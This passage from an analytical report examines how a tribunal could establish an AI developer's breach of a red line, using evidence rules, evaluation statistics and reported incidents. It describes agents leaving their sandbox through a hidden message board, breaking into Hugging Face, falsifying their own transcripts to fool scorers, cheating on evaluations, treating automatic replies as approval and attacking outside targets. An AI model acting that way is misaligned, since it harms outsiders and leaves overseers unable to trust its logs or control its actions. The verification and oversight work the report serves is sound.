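| Control of the evidence | Yes | Yes, though another tribunal had copies | Yes |
| Duty to produce it | Request from the Court | None, because the Court refused to order it | Yes, under WTO rules |
| Specific request | Yes | Yes, but only from Bosnia | Yes |
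| Excuse | Naval secrecy, which the Court did not test | National security, which the Court did not test | Two excuses, both rejected |
| Other evidence | The ships' conduct suggested innocent passage | Disputed between the majority and the dissent | Little evidence of cheap loans |

Canada's refusal came closest to meeting the conditions, but it failed the last one because Brazil had offered too little evidence of its own. An adverse inference can strengthen a case only if some evidence already supports it.

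The tribunal also has to ask who refused access. If the developer offers its logs but State B's security agency forbids it to hand them over, the refusal is little evidence against the developer. It may be some evidence against State B, which perhaps fears the logs would show that it failed to supervise the developer.

### Deleted logs

Missing records are harder to interpret than refused ones, since companies routinely delete logs to save storage or comply with privacy law. The timing of the deletion usually matters most. Suppose the test took place on 1 March and the developer's system deletes all logs after 30 days. If State A first complains on 10 April, the logs are already gone, and their absence is no evidence of a breach. If it complains on 20 March and the developer lets the system delete the logs on 31 March, the developer was at least careless. If an engineer deletes only that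 test's logs by hand on 21 March, the most likely explanation is that those logs were damaging.

Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may order measures to repair the harm when a party carelessly loses electronic records that it should have kept. But the judge may not tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable unless the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. An AI tribunal could sensibly adopt the same distinction between carelessness and intent, because careless record-keeping is common among companies that have nothing to hide.

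The duty to preserve records can begin before anyone makes an accusation. If the developer's own monitoring system reports a possible escape during the test, the developer knows at once that the logs matter. Drafters could have any such alert trigger the duty, and could also require developers to keep the logs of risky tests for at least a year. Losing the logs would then be a breach in itself, like Myanmar's failure to preserve evidence, which Mail & Guardian lists among the ICJ's findings.

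### Innocent parties also refuse

The main objection to adverse inferences is that innocent developers also have good reasons to refuse access. A model's weights are among its developer's most valuable assets, and its logs may reveal research methods that competitors want to copy. Staff messages can be embarrassing without proving anything, or can reveal a different offence. A government may block access because it does not want to set a precedent. Sometimes the accused does not have the evidence. Iraq, for example, was obliged to account for its weapons but could not document the destruction of stocks it no longer had.

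The strength of a refusal as evidence depends on how often innocent developers refuse. Suppose 90% of developers that broke the rule would refuse to open their logs, and so would 60% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5. With a prior of 20%, a refusal raises the probability of a breach only to

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Agreement to open the logs would be more informative than refusal. 10% of guilty developers would agree, compared with 40% of innocent ones, so agreement alone would lower the probability of guilt from 20% to about 6%, before anyone read the logs.

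The tribunal can make a refusal more informative by removing innocent reasons for it. It could limit the request to the two hours around the transfer, let the developer choose between several independent experts, and allow those experts to report only which account had sent the files. If 10% of innocent developers still refused on those terms, while 90% of guilty ones did, the likelihood ratio would rise to 9 and the probability of a breach to about 69%. That might justify a more intrusive inspection, but it would fall well short of "fully conclusive", and the tribunal would still need positive evidence that the agent had sent the files.

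## Evaluation results and their reproduction

State A could look for that evidence by testing the agent. If the developer hands over the model, inspectors can run it again and see whether it copies itself. Such an evaluation can show that the agent can copy itself (a capability) or that it sometimes does so without instructions (a tendency). It cannot show what the agent did during the developer's internal test.

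Suppose inspectors repeat the internal test 100 times and the agent copies itself in 30 runs. This makes State A's accusation of an escape more plausible. But the agent may not have copied itself in the original run, just as it didn't in the other 70, and an engineer could still have made the backup.

### Results depend on the test conditions

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-defended company network. The models had to take control of the company's research systems without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

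The test conditions favoured the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team responded to the attacks, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. The result therefore proves that the Astra models could take over this network from a position partly inside it, but not that they could have broken in from the internet. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

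In other respects the test may understate what the models can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI considers its results a minimum. Better tools or a larger budget might have produced faster or broader attacks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do not prove that it could never take over such a network.

### Three ways to check a result

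People use "reproduced" for three different checks, which catch different errors.

| Check | What changes | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | Nothing except chance | A lucky or unlucky run |
| Independent repetition | The laboratory and its staff, who follow the same written method | Mistakes or bias at the first laboratory |
| Another method | The tasks, tools and scoring | Flaws in the test itself |

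AISI's 12 runs make luck a poor explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's success, but the router had the same fault in every run. A copy of the network at a second laboratory would have had the fault too. Joint assessments, such as the one AISI and its American counterpart CAISI published on the model Kimi K3, have the same weakness if the partners share a test environment.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a different method, using challenges in which a model has to find or exploit weaknesses in software. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, though it failed most of the medium and hard ones. A faulty router at AISI can't explain that improvement. The two sets of results together support the claim that GPT-6 Astra is better at hacking, but Irregular's results do not confirm that it could take over a network like Zero Energy.

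Reruns matter because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. In an earlier AISI simulation, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If its true success rate was 20%, a second laboratory making five attempts would have had a 33% chance of seeing no success at all. It might then report that it had failed to reproduce the result, even though neither test was flawed. Ten attempts are also too few to establish the rate, since two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

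### What zero failures prove

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, it is approximately

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Even if an agent does not copy itself in any of 300 test runs, its true rate of self-copying could still be 1%. If the developer had run the agent 2,000 times, at that rate it would have copied itself about 20 times. The 300 runs therefore could not show that the developer had stayed within the red line, even if inspectors had watched every one.

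Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur is at APIsec Research Labs, and the paper is a preprint, but the mathematics is simple enough for anyone to check. It considers a set of 520 harmful requests, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, and asks whether a clean result can distinguish a model that misbehaves 0.1% of the time from one that does so 0.05% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

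(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the higher one a 44% chance after 520 clean answers. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, by contrast, the likelihood ratio is

(0.99 / 0.995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.073

and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. The same test is therefore good evidence about common misbehaviour and very weak evidence about rare misbehaviour. The calculations hold up apart from some rounding: Kaur gives 457 and 298 as the number of prompts needed to meet two standards at a 1% rate, and the exact answers are 458 and 299.

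The number of clean prompts an inspectorate needs also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who initially considers a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To distinguish a harmful rate of 1% from one half as high, the regulator would need about 915 clean prompts. This rises to 9,200 for a harmful rate of 0.1% and 92,000 for 0.01%. A red line against catastrophic behaviour probably concerns rates around 0.01% or lower, where it is impractical to clear a model using clean prompts alone.

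These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and often they are not. Test writers tend to produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of ten similar ones, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from about 0.6% to 1.1%.

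Laboratories also need to state what they counted. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, which recorded problems with four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the report did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers could estimate how many prompts were risky but not how often a user would get a harmful answer.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Kaur found that two sets of test prompts had little in common with 9,089 real user queries, but concedes that real attackers' prompts may be closer to the tests. Even so, 300 clean runs on a closed network would provide little evidence about an agent that has passwords for outside servers.

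### What one failure proves

A single genuine success can settle a claim about capability, such as whether an agent can copy itself at all. Runs in which it doesn't copy itself are weak evidence that it can't, because a capable agent may rarely do it. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio of a reported success as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the test would report a success by an agent that cannot copy itself.

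With a false-positive rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio is 100, and a positive result raises a prior probability of 20% to 96%. If the false-positive rate is 20%, the ratio falls to 5 and the same result raises the probability to 56%. The developer's best defence is therefore to challenge the test. It might argue that a tester had left a password in the agent's files, or that the agent had written a false success message without copying anything.

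AISI warns that a model can appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited the test instead. Every model AISI checked for this kind of cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, according to The Decoder. Inspectors testing for self-replication should therefore confirm that a working copy of the agent exists on the outside server before they record a success, and then check whether the agent can do it again.

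One failure is much less informative about how often a model misbehaves. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, and one with a 0.5% rate about three times. A single failure is therefore evidence for the lower rate, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.15 for 1% against 0.5%. Kaur writes that a clean result is 1.4 times as strong evidence as a single failure at these rates. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the safer model.

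### One model, several scores

Two laboratories can test the same model honestly and report very different results, because they count different things or give the model different tools.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated those attempts.

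| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours and did not mention cheating, State A could cite 270 hours and State B could cite 11.3 hours.

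Whether a result obtained through a loophole should count depends on the red line. If the red line concerns a model's ability to do long software projects, finding the answer in a hidden file should not count. If it concerns self-copying, escaping by exploiting a bug should count, but exploiting a bug in the scoring software should not, because fooling the scorer doesn't show that the agent can get out of the building's network.

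The harness, meaning the software, tools and settings through which testers run a model, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

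The effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, affected scores less than the harness did. With no extra reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. Press coverage nevertheless compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own reporting made this comparison. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that two harness settings tripled the older model's score.

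A common harness is right for ranking models, but inspectors testing a model against a rule about what it can do should use the best harness available to the developer. Otherwise, a model could pass an inspection in a weak harness and still cross the red line in the developer's own.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

Tendencies are harder to measure than capabilities because they depend on the situation and the instructions. In 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times and found that agents in ten of the runs had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The investigation established what those agents had done, but not whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar, so AISI used a simulation to examine that.

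*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. Other AI models simulated the computers, websites and people that GPT-6 Astra tried to reach. The researchers ran each scenario five times and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

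GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues counted attempts to deliver malicious code, including some that the simulated software maintainer blocked. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced a higher figure.

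The 29.2% figure does not predict how often GPT-6 Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. The team designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and the classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. The team also had some freedom in deciding what counted as an attack, because it sorted the model's actions into stages after seeing the results.

The model's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. The standard version listed the systems that the model could attack but did not rule out others. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the team added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," the count fell to 4 of 49. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 39% to 65% and 3% to 19%. The real uncertainty is greater because there were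 only ten scenarios, but chance is still unlikely to explain so large a drop.

These scenarios also raise the question of what counts as human approval. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always received the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its "best judgement". In 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. In the example case, the developer could point to a similar automatic message and claim to have approved the copying. A tribunal should reject that argument unless a person had read the request, but drafters could prevent the dispute by defining approval as a named person's decision about a specific action.

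OpenAI reached the opposite ranking with its own test of whether models exceed their authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both results may be accurate, since OpenAI might, for instance, have given clearer instructions, and AISI's added sentence shows how much difference that can make. Neither result justifies a general claim about which model is more likely to stay within its limits. The obvious next step is for each organisation to run the other's test.

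### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test many times without discovering this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring it on the road. Similarly, an AI model that recognises an evaluation could pass every rerun, even if nobody had programmed it to behave differently during tests.

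The main weakness of the supply-chain test was that the model could recognise it as a simulation. GPT-6 Astra spotted real errors in the simulation, such as a bug in a CAPTCHA, but elsewhere in its written reasoning it described the software maintainer as a real person. Souly and colleagues believe that recognising the simulation may have caused some of the attacks, since attacking a simulated target harms nobody, but they still consider the behaviour concerning. Recognition can also make attacks less likely if a model behaves better when the situation looks like a test.

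Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment, and the agent identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the agent recognises tests and holds back. Suppose a capable agent copies itself in 90% of tests and an incapable agent never does. A clean result, in which the agent doesn't copy itself, is then 0.10 times as likely from a capable agent as from an incapable one. If the capable agent recognises half the tests and holds back in those, it copies itself in only 45% of tests, and this likelihood ratio rises to 0.55. If it recognises every test and always holds back, the ratio is 1, and clean results can't distinguish the two agents, however often inspectors repeat the test.

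Inspectors can reduce this problem by replaying the developer's real task, with its original files and messages, instead of inventing a scenario. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, or look inside the model for signs that it recognised the test. Test recognition casts less doubt on a confirmed success when the claim is about capability, because an agent that copied itself during a test was able to do so even if it recognised the test.

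### Changed models and familiar tests

A developer can change a model without changing its name. If a second laboratory gets a different result a month later, it may be unclear whether the first laboratory made a mistake or the developer updated the model. In the example case, the developer would have an obvious incentive to train the agent, before handing it over, not to copy itself.

Even honest developers use several versions of a model. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The released version had stricter safeguards. This difference matters if a red line covers what the public can use, but not if it covers what a model can do inside the company.

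Contamination occurs when a test or its answers end up in a model's training data. A high score on a capability test may then reflect memory rather than skill. On a safety test, the model may have learned to refuse the published examples but not similar requests worded differently. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some tests private and replace any test that a developer has seen, because later versions of the model may have been trained on it.

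### A protocol for the example case

A tribunal that wants to know whether the accused agent can copy itself, and how often it does so under the developer's test conditions, could order the following steps.

1. The developer hands over the model, harness, settings and instructions from the day of the test. An official records a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash cannot prove that the developer handed over the right version, so the official compares it with any hash recorded before the accusation. The laboratories then run the files on their own computers rather than through the developer's online service.
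2. Before any run, the tribunal registers the claim, the number of runs and the scoring rule. For example, a run counts as self-copying only if a working copy of the model appears on a simulated outside server and no person approved it. The rule also covers cheating, crashes and unfinished runs.
3. The laboratories test the method on a model known to copy itself and on one that cannot. Without these controls, nobody can estimate how often the test misses a capable agent or wrongly flags an incapable one.
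4. Two laboratories run the test separately and do not see each other's results until both have finished, much as OPCW laboratories do with split samples. At least one also designs a test of its own.
5. Both keep full transcripts of every run, including the failed and abandoned ones, and let experts from each side read them. They can withhold from the public any details that would help someone build a dangerous agent.
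6. They report the number of successes, runs and distinct scenarios, with a 95% interval that allows for similarities between runs. They report each harness and set of instructions separately.

The laboratories need to be independent of the developer as well as of each other. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A tribunal's laboratories should be able to publish their findings without the developer's permission.

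Cost is not a good reason to run too few trials. A typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. Each run would take about 15 hours, but a laboratory could do many at once.

The tribunal should also decide in advance how to treat disagreement between laboratories. If one laboratory sees a single success in 300 runs and the other sees none, the results are compatible, and the tribunal should examine that success closely. If one sees six and the other none, chance is a weaker explanation, because under identical conditions all six would occur at the same laboratory only about 3% of the time. The laboratories should then exchange transcripts and look for a difference in their set-ups, such as an extra password or a missing line in the instructions, before the tribunal uses either result in a finding.

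## Logs, internal documents and incident investigations

To prove what the agent did during the developer's internal test, State A needs records from the day itself.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The commands the agent issued and the results | Whether the log is complete and true |
| Network traffic | How much data left, when, and where it went | What the data was, and what started the transfer |
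| Access records | Which account or key opened a system | Whether a person or the agent was using it |
| Model checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | Which version of the model ran | What that version did |
| Tickets, in which staff log alerts and requests | Who asked for or approved something, and when | Whether they understood the risk |
| Staff messages | What people knew and said | Anything they discussed elsewhere |

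The reliability of these records depends on whether they are complete, whether their timestamps agree, and whether anyone could have altered them. It also depends on the chain of custody, the documented history of who has held them. The best check is usually a matching record held by someone else. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised all of these issues.

### The match between two companies' records

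Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal software server and to reach the internet through it. They then found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed online, and broke into the company's servers between 11 and 13 July. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

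Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's software server and the same outside storage account.

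The credentials alone were weak evidence of a link, because the agents had found some of them on public pages, where another attacker could also have found them. The server name and the storage account are much harder to explain as coincidence. In the example case, the hosting company could provide records showing a similar match, but its servers are in State A's territory, so State B would ask whether State A had tampered with the records.

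### Who had access to what

OpenAI had its own systems, logs and staff, and help from the security firm CrowdStrike. It also invited three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. The three received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they questioned nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

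### Where 1,200 and 700 came from

Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The first number came from a text search for the board's address, which matched 1,196 transcripts. Anyone with the same files could repeat the search and get the same count.

To check that the files were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their files were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a reasonable best estimate, but with one miss in 100, other agents could account for as much as about 5%.

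The figure of 700 required more interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and flagged agents that had attacked Hugging Face or had clearly helped, for example by searching for exposed passwords, so the number that got into the servers was probably lower. If the model missed 10% of the participants and wrongly flagged 10% of the other agents, the true number of participants would be about 725. The total would be nearly right, but about 48 of the 700 would have been flagged by mistake. Someone should therefore read an agent's transcript before a tribunal finds that the agent took part.

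GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught their AI analysts making several errors, and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. But people could not have read so many transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text).

### Missing records and false entries

OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues traced messages to their authors and found that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis, estimated that the first set covered roughly 30% of that activity, and provided the larger set.

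The investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts only when they had the larger set. The agents' reasoning indicated that they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify cheats. They developed a way to make a transcript show a command or result that differed from the real one. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such entries. The falsified entries that were found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

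OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. A tribunal would need to find out whether they are separate, because it would want to use whichever log the agents could not access.

A common protection against tampering is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone holding an earlier copy of the latest hash can detect the change. But a hash chain would not have exposed these falsified transcripts, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. Detecting them requires a second record from outside the agent's reach, such as a traffic log kept on another machine.

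The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. In the example case, an error that large could make an engineer appear to have been connected during the transfer when she had gone home.

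The chain of custody also had a gap. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the server, so they could have deleted or changed entries. The investigators considered material changes unlikely because the only attempts they had seen failed, but they had no transcripts from the week before the copy was made.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

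OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They based this partly on an AI analysis of the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The analysis labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labelled the scorer as the main aim of about 60% and solutions or transcripts as the main aim of about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

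The two accounts are closer than they sound, since most of the agents' reasoning mentioned both aims. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's review thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Everyone agrees that the agents broke into outside computers, so their aims would not matter under a red line against doing that. A charge under a red line that required an intent to cause damage would probably fail on this evidence.

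### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident took place between 25 and 28 July, in runs involving seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so counting them as two independent incidents would be misleading. Scientific American reported that one Mythos 5 agent targeted a human software maintainer, who rejected its code, and that AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

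AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so the incident would not breach a red line against escaping from a test environment. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks, and the programmer Simon Willison found the result unsurprising given both decisions (Willison quotes AISI's explanation on his blog). The incident could breach a red line against unauthorised attacks on outsiders, but AISI was running the agents, so a finding against Anthropic would need further evidence, such as evidence that it had misled AISI about the model.

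AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but a tribunal could not infer from this how long the agents had been active before then. AISI also investigated its own test, but the maintainer should have a separate record of the rejected code, which an outsider could use to check at least that part of AISI's account.

### What OpenAI knew

Logs can prove that a break-in happened, but tickets and messages are better evidence of whether the company saw it coming. OpenAI's own timeline includes several warnings:

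- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and added restrictions.
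- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The timeline is good evidence that some staff knew agents were getting around their restrictions, but much weaker evidence that anyone expected an attack on another company. Nothing in it suggests that staff knew of the break-in while it was happening. OpenAI says the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response.

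An accuser would do better to argue that OpenAI *should* have known of the risk. By 5 July its staff had found a serious compromise of the server and had already linked agents to the server's misuse. OpenAI's best reply is that it fixed the flaw it knew about and the agents then used a different one.

To decide between these arguments, a tribunal would need the original tickets rather than OpenAI's summary of them. The ticket from 27 June might show who read the alert and why they let the run continue. The tribunal should also ask for similar alerts from the same month. If the team had received 200 harmless scanning alerts, its mistake would be easier to understand than if it had received two.

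Documents can also show whether someone authorised an action in advance. OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, but this does not show that it authorised a break-in, because the agents' instructions limited them to a specified flaw in their target. In the example case, a ticket requesting a backup before the transfer would strongly support the developer. A ticket created after State A complained would be very weak evidence, so the tribunal should check when the ticketing system first saved the ticket.

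The table applies the two standards of proof from earlier to the claims in both incidents.

| Claim | Reasonable grounds to believe | Fully conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably, given the matching records and OpenAI's admission |
| About 700 agents took part | Yes, on the investigators' broad definition | No, because an AI model did the counting |
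| An agent in AISI's test targeted a real maintainer | Yes | Probably, if the maintainer's records match |
| Some OpenAI staff knew that agents were evading restrictions | Yes | Only if the original tickets confirm it |
| OpenAI's leaders knew that agents would attack outsiders | No | No |

### When the developer investigates itself

OpenAI's admissions about the warnings are credible because they hurt the company, and the ICJ gives particular weight to such statements. OpenAI's claim that its leaders did not understand the message board's significance helps the company, so it needs independent support. A developer could also admit to carelessness to avoid questions about what it knew.

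The outside investigation could not supply that support, because OpenAI's response to the incident was outside its scope. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents and their behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

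OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and required the investigators to paraphrase the others. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that a wish not to discourage future invitations affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

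A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. That would be a better model for establishing a breach. A tribunal might also never see what CrowdStrike found. OpenAI's report lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist the company's lawyers, and in US litigation such an arrangement can keep an expert's work confidential.

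OpenAI could have published only its own account. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident the day after linking its agents to the attack, and later invited the investigators back twice when they said their data was incomplete. A company that expected to be found in breach might have cooperated less. An AI agreement should therefore let inspectors choose the period they examine, select their own sample of transcripts and keep a sealed copy of the full records.

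One reasonable objection to giving inspectors such a broad remit is that it would slow them down. METR accepts that a full investigation, including of causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. In the example case, inspectors could first report what sent the files to the server, then investigate what the company's managers knew.

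## Whistleblowers and other insiders

Insiders can report facts about a breach that were never logged. If a manager tells an engineer in the corridor to keep quiet about an escape, only the two of them know about that instruction. Insiders can also say which records exist, so that inspectors know what to ask for.

Suppose an engineer at the developer in the example case tells State A that she watched the agent copy itself to the rented servers, and that her manager then invented the story about a backup.

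### What makes an insider credible

A tribunal should ask how an insider knows what she claims. She is a witness to a test if she was monitoring it, but if she heard about it from a colleague, the colleague is the witness. Seniority is a poor guide, because a head of safety may have had nothing to do with the test. The tribunal should also check whether the insider was still there when the relevant work was done. The OPCW objected that one of the inspectors who disputed its Douma findings had left the organisation before most of the analysis took place.

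A whistleblower's account deserves more weight if other evidence could prove it wrong. "The agent escaped" is hard to check, but "the transfer began at 2.10 a.m. and set off two alerts" can be checked against the hosting company's records. Genuine documents from the time are better still. Honest people often misremember small details, so a tribunal should worry more if her central claim changes, especially if it grows after she reads press coverage of the case. Another engineer who tells the same story adds much less if he heard it from her.

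A whistleblower's motive is easy to overrate. An engineer who is angry about losing her job has a reason to exaggerate, but she may also have less reason to protect the company. Her motive matters most when her word is the only evidence for a claim, and it matters little if server records confirm what she says.

### Vanunu, Natanz and Kamel

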